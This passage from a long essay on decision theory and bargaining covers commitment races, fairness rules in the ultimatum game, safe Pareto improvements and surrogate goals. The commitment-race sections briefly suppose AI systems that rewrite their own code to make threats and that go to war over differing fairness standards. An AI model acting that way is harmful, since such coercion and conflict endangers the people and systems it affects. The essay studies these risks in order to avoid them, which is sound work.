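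As in the blackmail case, followers of CDT and FDT can agree about which commitments are worth making in advance. For this reason, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes calling the project of FDT's supporters "commitment theory". Followers of CDT and FDT still disagree about what an agent should do if it never made the commitment. Schwarz calls FDT's advice insane in both the twin dilemma and the blackmail case. The program results don't settle this dispute, because they concern players who did bind themselves.

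Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, explain cooperation without commitments by assuming that intentions leak out. A *translucent* player intends to cooperate, but believes that if she changed her mind, the other player might notice, for example because she looked guilty, and defect too. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, where b is more than c. Let α be the probability she assigns to the other noticing a change of mind, and β the probability that he cooperates if he notices nothing. Her expected payoffs are:

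- Cooperating: βb − c
- Defecting: (1 − α)βb

So she should cooperate if αβb is at least c. If b is 3, c is 1 and β is 0.8, α has to be at least about 0.42.

Capraro and Halpern note that this fits experiments in which people cooperate more when the benefit is higher and the cost is lower. But several other agents would behave in the same way:

| Agent | Cooperates if |
|---|---|
| Selfish and translucent | αβb ≥ c |
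| Follows CDT and gives the other's payoff a weight of a | ab ≥ c |
| *Homo moralis* with degree of morality k, follows CDT | kb ≥ c |
| Selfish, follows FDT, gives probability m to a shared function | mb ≥ c |

We therefore can't learn by varying the costs and benefits whether someone cooperates because of her values, her decision rule or a belief about how easily others can read her intentions. We might learn this by putting a screen between the players. A translucent player should cooperate less behind a screen, because α is lower, while the other three have no reason to change.

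Translucency is compatible with CDT, because a player's change of mind causes the other player to react. FDT can recommend silence even when no signal passes between the twins. However, people also cooperate in anonymous experiments over computers, where they can't see each other's faces. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring their everyday beliefs about being noticed into the laboratory, and cite evidence that pictures of watching eyes make people more generous. If they are right, these players are wrong about α. Capraro and Halpern's model also doesn't explain why the other player would cooperate in the first place. *Translucent Players* (2016), a later version of the same work, mentions an equilibrium in which everyone reasons this way, but says it requires strong assumptions about the players' beliefs.

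### Racing to commit

Players who submit programs commit at the same time, and their commitments can depend on each other. Without such an arrangement, each player may try to commit before the other. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents who care only about the consequences of their options and ignore whether someone created those options by behaving badly. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to any credible threat. Among such agents, whoever commits first has a great deal of control over the others.

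An agent commits second if she learns of the other's commitment before making her own, even if she makes hers earlier in time. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before finding out too much about the other. Kokotajlo observes that these agents would do better as a group if they all spent longer learning and thinking, but that each benefits from committing early.

This can go wrong in Chicken. Suppose each driver can either commit to going straight now or wait and see. If both wait, they agree to swerve. If only one commits, the other swerves. The payoffs are then the same as before, with "commit" in place of "go straight". A driver should commit if she thinks the other is less than 10% likely to commit. If both drivers put that chance at 5%, each expects 0.45 from committing and −0.05 from waiting, so both commit and get −10.

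The drivers would do less damage if they had accurate beliefs about each other. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits 10% of the time and they crash in one game out of a hundred. But accurate beliefs are hard to form in a race, because each driver is trying to avoid learning about the other.

Kokotajlo worries mainly about AI systems that could bind themselves by changing their own code. Threats made by humans are usually less reliable than that. He describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and he notes that this could have gone very badly if she had been able to commit to it.

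### How updateless reasoning raises the stakes

An agent who follows UDT chooses a policy as if she had not yet made any observations. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and thinks agents in a race will want to become updateless as soon as possible. Being updateless can also stop an agent from giving way when she sees that she has lost the race.

Suppose a driver chooses her policy before learning anything about her opponent. She assigns probability v to his being responsive, meaning that he predicts her policy and does whatever is best for him given that policy. Otherwise, he is stubborn and goes straight whatever her policy is. If her policy is always to go straight, a responsive opponent swerves and she gets 1, while a stubborn one crashes into her and she gets −10. Her expected payoff is therefore v − 10(1 − v). If her policy is to swerve when she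 sees that he has committed to going straight, both kinds of opponent commit and she gets −1. Always going straight is therefore better if v is above 9/11, or about 82%.

If both drivers put v at 90%, both adopt the policy of going straight. Then each sees that the other's steering wheel is gone. An agent who follows CDT and still has her wheel would swerve, but the updateless drivers carry out their policies and crash. They would avoid this if they knew they computed the same function, since going straight would then guarantee a crash. The danger is greatest for agents who reason differently, or who chose their policies before finding out whether they reason alike.

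Limits on computation may restrain the race. A commitment influences another agent only if he can work out what it is, so a complicated policy may not deter anyone. An agent who commits before thinking also risks choosing a policy that doesn't suit the situations she will face. Both problems favour simple policies chosen with a fair amount of knowledge, which is close to Nesov's suggestion that agents set aside only some of what they know. The limit on proof length in FairBot has a similar effect, because a program that stops searching too soon misses the proof it needs and defects.

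But limited agents can also overlook things. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin worry that a race could push an agent to adopt a policy before she has thought of some important possibilities. They propose that when she becomes aware of a new possibility, she should revise her original probabilities to include it, and then ask whether she would still have made the commitment. This would help a driver who had never thought of stubborn opponents, but not the two drivers above, who had considered them and thought them unlikely.

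*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that an agent could escape the pressure by refusing to simulate the other side until she had committed. The author later found what he called a potentially fatal flaw in his argument, and now claims only that his solution could stop slightly incompatible commitments from leading to disaster. Refusing to simulate the other side protects an agent from being influenced, but two agents who both refuse can easily make incompatible commitments.

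### Refusing to reward hasty commitments

Agents could also discourage races to commit first by refusing to give way to anyone who commits too early. In the game of chicken, this means driving straight at an opponent who has thrown out her steering wheel. Such a refusal would be a procedural value in Ngo's sense, since agents with quite different aims could share it.

A small share of drivers with this value would be enough to change the incentives. If a share g of drivers refuse to yield to hasty commitments, and nobody can tell who they are, committing is worth (1 − g) − 10g on average, compared with 0 for waiting and agreeing to swerve. Committing is therefore worse than waiting once g is above 1/11, or about 9%.

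However, when refusers are hard to identify, drivers who yield also benefit from the deterrence while avoiding the crashes. A selfish driver would rather let others refuse. Someone who cares about not rewarding hasty commitments may refuse anyway, although under CDT she would prefer a crash to yielding only if her dislike of yielding had a disutility greater than 9.

If others can see who refuses, refusing can benefit the agent herself. Let o be the share of opportunists, who commit only against people who would yield, and s the share of stubborn drivers, who commit against everyone. A refuser loses 10s on average and a yielder loses o + s, so refusing is better if opportunists outnumber stubborn drivers by more than nine to one. With 30% opportunists and 2% stubborn drivers, the refuser loses 0.2 and the yielder 0.32. If the share of stubborn drivers rises to 5% and the share of opportunists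 stays the same, the refuser loses 0.5 and the yielder 0.35.

So this value works best against people who find out about it before they commit and change their plans as a result. It doesn't deter someone who committed earlier, or who is willing to crash. Both sides also have to agree on which acts are hasty or unfair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that both resolve to punish bullies, but disagree slightly about how much one may demand before it counts as bullying. When they meet years later, they end up at war. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* finds no convincing argument that most superintelligent systems would converge on compatible ideas of fairness. If they don't, each side may consider its own demand reasonable and the other's bullying.

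## Bargaining over how to divide the gains

Agents who are willing to cooperate still have to settle the terms. Suppose Ann and Ben will receive 10 units of some good if they agree on how to divide them, and nothing if they don't. Every division that uses all 10 units is *Pareto optimal*, meaning neither can get more unless the other gets less. Every such division is also stable. For example, if Ann expects Ben to insist on 7, she does best to accept 3, and if Ben expects her to accept 3, he does best to insist on 7.

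Ways of achieving cooperation usually don't settle how to divide the gains. Tennenholtz's programs can sustain any division that leaves both players above their threat points. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) proves a similar result for agents who can't communicate but treat their own choices as evidence of what others will choose. Using Spohn's notion of equilibrium, he shows that any Pareto improvement on a Nash equilibrium can itself be an equilibrium among such agents.

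People may not even agree that a proposed deal is an improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that two drivers playing chicken could toss a coin to decide who swerves. But if each is confident that the other would swerve anyway, neither will want the coin toss.

### The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks one of the available outcomes, given what each person would get if the talks failed (the *disagreement point*). Treutlein lists four conditions that a good solution should plausibly meet:

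- Nobody does worse than at the disagreement point.
- The outcome is Pareto optimal.
- The outcome doesn't depend on the zero or unit of anyone's utility function.
- Swapping the people's names doesn't change what each position receives.

Several solutions meet all four conditions. The *Nash solution* is the outcome with the largest product of the two people's gains over the disagreement point. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each person the same fraction of the most that person could have gained.

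The two solutions differ if, for example, Ben has no use for more than 5 units. Let each person's utility be the number of units he or she can use:

| | Ann | Ben | Product of gains | Fraction of best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5 | 5 | 25 | Ann 1/2, Ben all |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6⅔ | 3⅓ | 22.2 | 2/3 each |

If Ben could use all 10 units, both solutions would give each person 5. The Nash solution still gives each person 5 when Ben can use at most 5, because it satisfies *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that removing outcomes it wouldn't have picked doesn't change the one it picks. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ben less because the most he could get has fallen. One can defend the Nash division on the grounds that Ben has lost only options he wouldn't have got anyway, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky division on the grounds that an equal split gives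 Ben everything he can use but Ann only half of what she can use.

Treutlein favours the Nash solution for agents who can't communicate, because they need a solution that others are likely to arrive at too. The Nash solution also emerges from a model of haggling in which people take turns making offers and the talks have a small chance of collapsing after each refusal.

Neither solution compares the two people's gains on a common scale, which can have odd results. In an example from *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob divide 100 tokens, which Alice can cash for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. Both solutions give them 50 tokens each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. If Bob can pay Alice, he should cash all the tokens, and both solutions then give each of them $500 million. A commenter thought this equal split of the money couldn't be fair because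 it ignored how little the tokens were worth in Alice's hands. The reply was that the money depended equally on both people's agreement.

### Gauthier's bargain before the bargain

Gauthier's constrained maximiser cooperates only on terms close to those of a fair bargain, so he needed an account of which bargains are fair. He proposed *minimax relative concession*. Each person starts by claiming the most she could get without pushing anyone below their initial position. Her relative concession is then

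(claim − what she gets) / (claim − initial position)

and the fair bargain makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. Ann claims 10 and Ben claims 5. If they get 5 each, Ann concedes half her claim and Ben concedes nothing. If they get 6⅔ and 3⅓, each concedes a third, and under any other division somebody concedes more. With two people, Gauthier's principle always agrees with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

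A constrained maximiser applies this account of bargaining even when nobody has bargained. She works out what she and the other person would have agreed on, and acts on those terms. The account therefore does more than describe how self-interested people bargain. It is fairly clear why someone might keep an agreement she has made, but much less clear why she should keep a hypothetical one.

Gauthier also adapts a proviso from John Locke, under which a person's initial bargaining position can't include what she gained by making others worse off. Suppose Ann seized 4 of the 10 units before the talks and would keep them if the talks failed. Minimax relative concession would then give her about 7.3 units and Ben 2.7. The proviso moves her starting point back to zero, which reduces her share by about 0.6 units. Gauthier argues that people won't cooperate with someone who bargains from stolen gains,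 but a self-interested Ben would rather have 2.7 units than nothing. The proviso therefore looks like a moral constraint that the bargainers must already accept, which fits Uzan-Milofsky's complaint that Gauthier built impartiality into rationality.

### Two ways to resist an unfair offer

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to divide 10 units with a responder. If she accepts, each gets the proposed share, and if she rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about her own share accepts a single unit under both CDT and EDT, so a proposer who knows this will offer 1.

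In practice, according to Yudkowsky in *Ultimatum Game*, 85% of proposers offer at least 4 out of 10 dollars, and responders often reject lower offers. Either the responder's values or her decision procedure could explain these rejections.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt took the first approach in 1999. In their model of *inequity aversion*, people dislike getting less than others, and usually also dislike getting more, though not as strongly. If a responder gets a share s of the total, which is less than half, her utility is

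s − a × [(1 − s) − s]

where a measures how much she dislikes being behind. Rejection has a utility of 0, because both people then get nothing. She therefore rejects any share below a/(1 + 2a). If a is 2, she rejects anything under 40%. She can follow CDT throughout, because she really does prefer nothing for both of them to 3 units for her and 7 for him.

Yudkowsky instead changes the procedure. His responder wants only units for herself and considers 5 each fair. She accepts any offer of 5 or more. If the proposer offers q, which is less than 5, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/(10 − q). An offer of 4 would leave him with 6, so she accepts it with a probability just under 5/6, and he gets just under 5 on average. He would have done better by offering 5. Yudkowsky suggests raising 5/(10 − q) to the power of 1.01, which produces the figures in the third column:

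| Offer | Inequity-averse, a = 2 | Yudkowsky's rule | People in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Accepts | Accepts | 96% accept |
| 4 | Indifferent | Accepts with chance 83% | 79% accept |
| 3 | Rejects | Accepts with chance 71% | 45% accept |
| 2 | Rejects | Accepts with chance 62% | 27% accept |
| 1 | Rejects | Accepts with chance 55% | 20% accept |

The experimental figures are consistent with two explanations. Perhaps 79% of people have an a below 2, or perhaps each person accepts an offer of 4 about 79% of the time. To find out which is right, one would have to make the same offer to the same person repeatedly.

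People also punish low offers more than Yudkowsky's rule requires. In these experiments, a proposer who offered 3 would keep 3.15 on average, compared with 4.80 if he offered 5. Yudkowsky thinks this could make sense if some responders are soft. Suppose most responders accept an offer of 3 with 70% probability, which gives the proposer 4.9 on average, but soft responders accept it with 90% probability, which gives him 6.3. If more than one responder in 14 is soft, a proposer facing a stranger does better on average by offering 3 than by offering 5, so the other responders have a reason to reject low offers more often.

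Yudkowsky's rule also requires the responder to reject some offers even when doing so only hurts her. As with refusing blackmail, FDT can recommend this if the proposer has predicted her policy, but CDT can't. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* accordingly describes someone who refuses an offer of 4 with 17% probability as gaining a reputation for rationality, rather than for useful irrationality. If the proposer can't predict the responder's policy at all, her rejections waste units without improving the offer.

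### What it costs to disagree about fairness

Suppose the proposer isn't trying to exploit anyone. He did more of the work and sincerely thinks he should have 6 units, or perhaps 7, while the responder thinks 5 each is fair. If her a is just under 2, so that she accepts an offer of 4, the average results are:

| Proposer's offer | Inequity-averse responder | Responder who follows Yudkowsky's rule |
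|---|---|---|
| 4 | He gets 6, she gets 4 | He gets 4.99, she gets 3.33 |
| 3 | Both get nothing | He gets 4.98, she gets 2.14 |

Inequity aversion wastes none of the gains in the smaller disagreement and all of the gains in the larger one. Yudkowsky's rule wastes 1.7 units in the smaller disagreement and 2.9 in the larger. *Probabilistic Negotiation* explains its leniency by noting that an unfair offer may be an honest mistake.

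But the inequity-averse responder is easier to exploit. A selfish proposer who knows her tastes will offer 4 even if he agrees that 5 would be fair. By her own standards, she then gains almost nothing from the deal, because her dislike of being 2 units behind cancels out the 4 units she receives. A stronger dislike would get her better offers but cause more deals to fail. If a is 12, she rejects any share below 48%, including the sincere offer of 4.

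Yudkowsky's rule is one case of a principle he had proposed in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, that an agent should accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would under the bargain the agent considers fair. Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful version in the comments, in which each person gets what the *other* considers that person's fair share. In the smaller disagreement, the proposer would get 5 and the responder 4, so they would waste only one unit.

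Another commenter objected that under Armstrong's version, the proposer gets 5 whatever he claims for himself, so he has no reason to be moderate. If he is even slightly spiteful, he will claim everything and leave the other player with nothing. Even a tiny penalty for unreasonable claims would prevent this. Some waste may be unavoidable, though. Yudkowsky reports that Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can always be Pareto optimal and give people no incentive to lie about their utility functions.

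### Where the standard comes from

To apply Yudkowsky's rule to an unfair offer, the responder must already know that 5 is fair. Bargaining solutions could supply this number, but different solutions give different numbers. If Ben can use only 5 units, Ann might offer him the Kalai–Smorodinsky share of 3⅓ when he considers the Nash share of 5 fair. Under Yudkowsky's rule, he would accept with a probability just under 3/4, so they would waste about a quarter of the units on average, even though both were following a respectable theory of fairness.

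FDT doesn't settle how to divide the gains. Yudkowsky says that nobody has derived a formal solution for two agents who both follow theories in FDT's family. If an updateless responder faces a proposer who follows CDT, she can adopt a policy of rejecting anything below 9, and the proposer will give her 9. If the proposer is updateless and the responder follows CDT, the proposer offers 1 and the responder accepts. If both are updateless, each wants the other to adapt, as in a commitment race.

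Two FDT agents dividing 10 units won't necessarily split them equally, even if they are certain that they compute the same function. Suppose each is equally likely to be the proposer, and they choose a shared policy before learning their roles. A policy of offering 1 and accepting 1 gives 9 units to the proposer and 1 to the responder, so each agent gets 5 on average, the same as with a policy of offering 5. If utility is proportional to units, they have no reason to prefer the equal split. If utility is the square root of units, the equal split has an expected utility of about 2.24 and the unequal one 2, so their values, rather than FDT, make them choose the equal split.

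Yudkowsky suggests that fairness acts as a focal point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it too. If others follow his rule, nobody gains by claiming more or less than others consider her fair share. Like honesty in Ngo's account of procedural values, such a standard is useful because people share it.

We can examine whether the standard is a value or part of a procedure by imagining that a machine divides the units at random and gives the responder 3. If she dislikes inequality itself, with a = 2, she still rejects the offer. Yudkowsky's responder accepts it, because a machine doesn't adjust its offers to her policy. He compares this to a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain, which nobody should refuse. He also cites supporting experiments by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in which people were much more likely to accept 2 dollars out of 10 if the rules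 prevented the proposer from offering more.

This is good evidence against a simple dislike of unequal results, but someone might value *being treated fairly*, in which case how the offer came about could be part of the outcome for her. Her standard of fairness could also change while her aims and her rule stayed the same. If she moved to a country where proposers customarily keep 6, she could still want units for herself and follow Yudkowsky's rule, but count 4 rather than 5 as her fair share. *Cooperative Oracles*, which formalises his principle, represents the standard separately by giving each player both a utility function and a "fair set" of outcomes in which she doesn't feel exploited.

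### Limiting losses without agreeing on a standard

People who can't agree on what is fair may still agree to limit the harm if bargaining fails. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) studies players who leave their decisions to representatives. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the game or the representatives' instructions that leaves every player at least as well off, however the representatives would otherwise have played.

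In one example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert and may go to war over it. They could agree to send lawyers instead of soldiers, and tell their representatives to treat a clash between lawyers as though it were a war. The representatives would then have the same incentives as before and should make the same demands, but if both insisted on the desert, nobody would die. The countries change what their representatives value but not how the representatives make decisions.

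Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a numerical example based on chicken. One driver has an extra option, conceding, which gives him nothing and gives the other driver 8. He would never choose it by himself, because swerving is always better for him. Before playing, the drivers agree to write down "dare" or "swerve" and to let the result determine what they do:

| What they write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
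|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first driver writes "dare", the second concedes and the first gives him 3 of her payoff of 8. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a crash, and otherwise both swerve. The average payoff from this lottery is −2.

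Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the agreement preserves the drivers' incentives. In both games, a driver should dare if she thinks the other is more than 5/6 likely to swerve. Neither driver has to say what would be fair or predict what the other will write. The argument assumes that the drivers never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) acknowledges that results of this kind rely on these assumptions. The drivers must also be able to bind themselves to the agreement.

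A standard of fairness may still matter when the drivers choose between agreements. Another safe improvement on the same game gives the first driver 6 and the second 2 when only the first dares, and −4.5 and −5.5 when both dare. The first driver would prefer this version unless she thought a crash was fairly likely, but the second would always prefer the version in the table.

The method also can't improve the ultimatum game if the players have only the 10 units to work with. A split of 5 and 5 is already Pareto optimal, and so is a split of 6 and 4, so a safe improvement can't change either. A rescaling that leaves two of a player's payoffs unchanged leaves them all unchanged, including the zero for rejection. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if an outsider is willing to bet on the result, players can escape this limit in almost any game that isn't purely competitive.

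*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses a broader definition, under which players' programs can renegotiate when their original demands would lead to an inefficient result. In the ultimatum game, renegotiation could make a rejection less harmful to both players, but that would make low offers more attractive to the proposer. If both players get 4 after a rejection instead of nothing, a proposer who offers 4 averages about 5.7 under Yudkowsky's original probabilities. To keep his average below 5, the responder has to reject slightly more than half the time. She then gets 4 either way, instead of averaging 3.33 without renegotiation, and he still averages just under 5.

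A *surrogate goal* reduces the harm from threats by changing an agent's values. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes making an AI agent care as much about preventing something harmless as about preventing the harm that someone might threaten. In the blackmail case, the victim could appoint a negotiator who minds the destruction of a worthless photograph as much as the victim's exposure. Since exposure would hurt the blackmailer too, he has a reason to threaten the photograph instead. If the negotiator refuses and he carries out his threat, the victim loses nothing she cares about.

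This could help whether the negotiator tends to pay or to refuse, and nobody has to judge who has the stronger bargaining position. But the blackmailer has to believe that the negotiator really has the new goal. DiGiovanni (2026) also warns in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that people might make commitments incompatible with a safe improvement before anyone proposes it.

### Finding out what one wants

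Bargainers can also gain by learning more about their own values. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, imagine an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both claim it. At first they consider only how much of the orange each should get. On reflection, the arborist realises she mainly wants the seeds, and the baker realises he mainly wants the rind. If she takes the inside and he takes the rind, both do better than with half the orange each.

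Suppose the arborist and the baker each value the whole orange at 1 and half of it at 0.5. If, on reflection, she puts 80% of her weight on the inside and he puts 80% of his on the rind, they can get 0.8 each. If both put 80% on the inside, they still get 0.5 each, so neither loses by reflecting.

London and Mohseni prove a general theorem about bargainers who use the Nash solution both before and after they learn that a good has two separable parts. Its main assumptions are:

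- Each person's present valuation of a share equals what she expects her valuation of it to be after reflection.
- The two people's uncertainties about what they will learn are independent and spread smoothly over a range of possibilities.
- There is some chance that they will weight the parts differently.
- Reflection costs nothing.

The conclusion is that both people expect to do strictly better by reflecting.

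London and Mohseni explain this by saying that the Nash solution benefits both parties when new options raise the product of gains, but it can leave one of them worse off. Suppose the baker values the inside and the rind equally, and in proportion to how much he gets. The arborist also gives them equal weight, but a tenth of the inside contains all the seeds she can use. If they divide the orange as a whole, the Nash solution gives her a tenth of it, which is worth 0.55 to her, and leaves him with 0.9. If they divide the parts separately, she gets a tenth of the inside and 45% of the rind, and each party's share is worth 0.725. The product of gains rises from 0.495 to 0.526, but the baker's gain falls from 0.9 to 0.725.

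Smoothing these valuations slightly and adding a little uncertainty would satisfy the theorem's stated assumptions, so the theorem appears to need a further condition. If each person's value for each part is proportional to the amount she gets, as in the 80% example, neither can lose.

How far the arborist's values have changed is also debatable. She probably wanted seeds all along, and she discovered a better way to divide the orange. London and Mohseni describe refinement as adding precision to commitments that people already endorse, and they recommend refining one's values before maximising expected utility. A procedure for refining values can therefore come before the decision rule without replacing it.

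Whether reflection benefits both people can depend on how they bargain. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the arborist and the baker in the last example get 2/3 each if they divide the orange as a whole and 0.725 each if they divide its parts. Separating the parts adds options without changing the best result either could get, and adding options in this way never makes anyone worse off under this solution. Under the Nash solution, by contrast, the baker would do better if neither of them thought of separating the parts.
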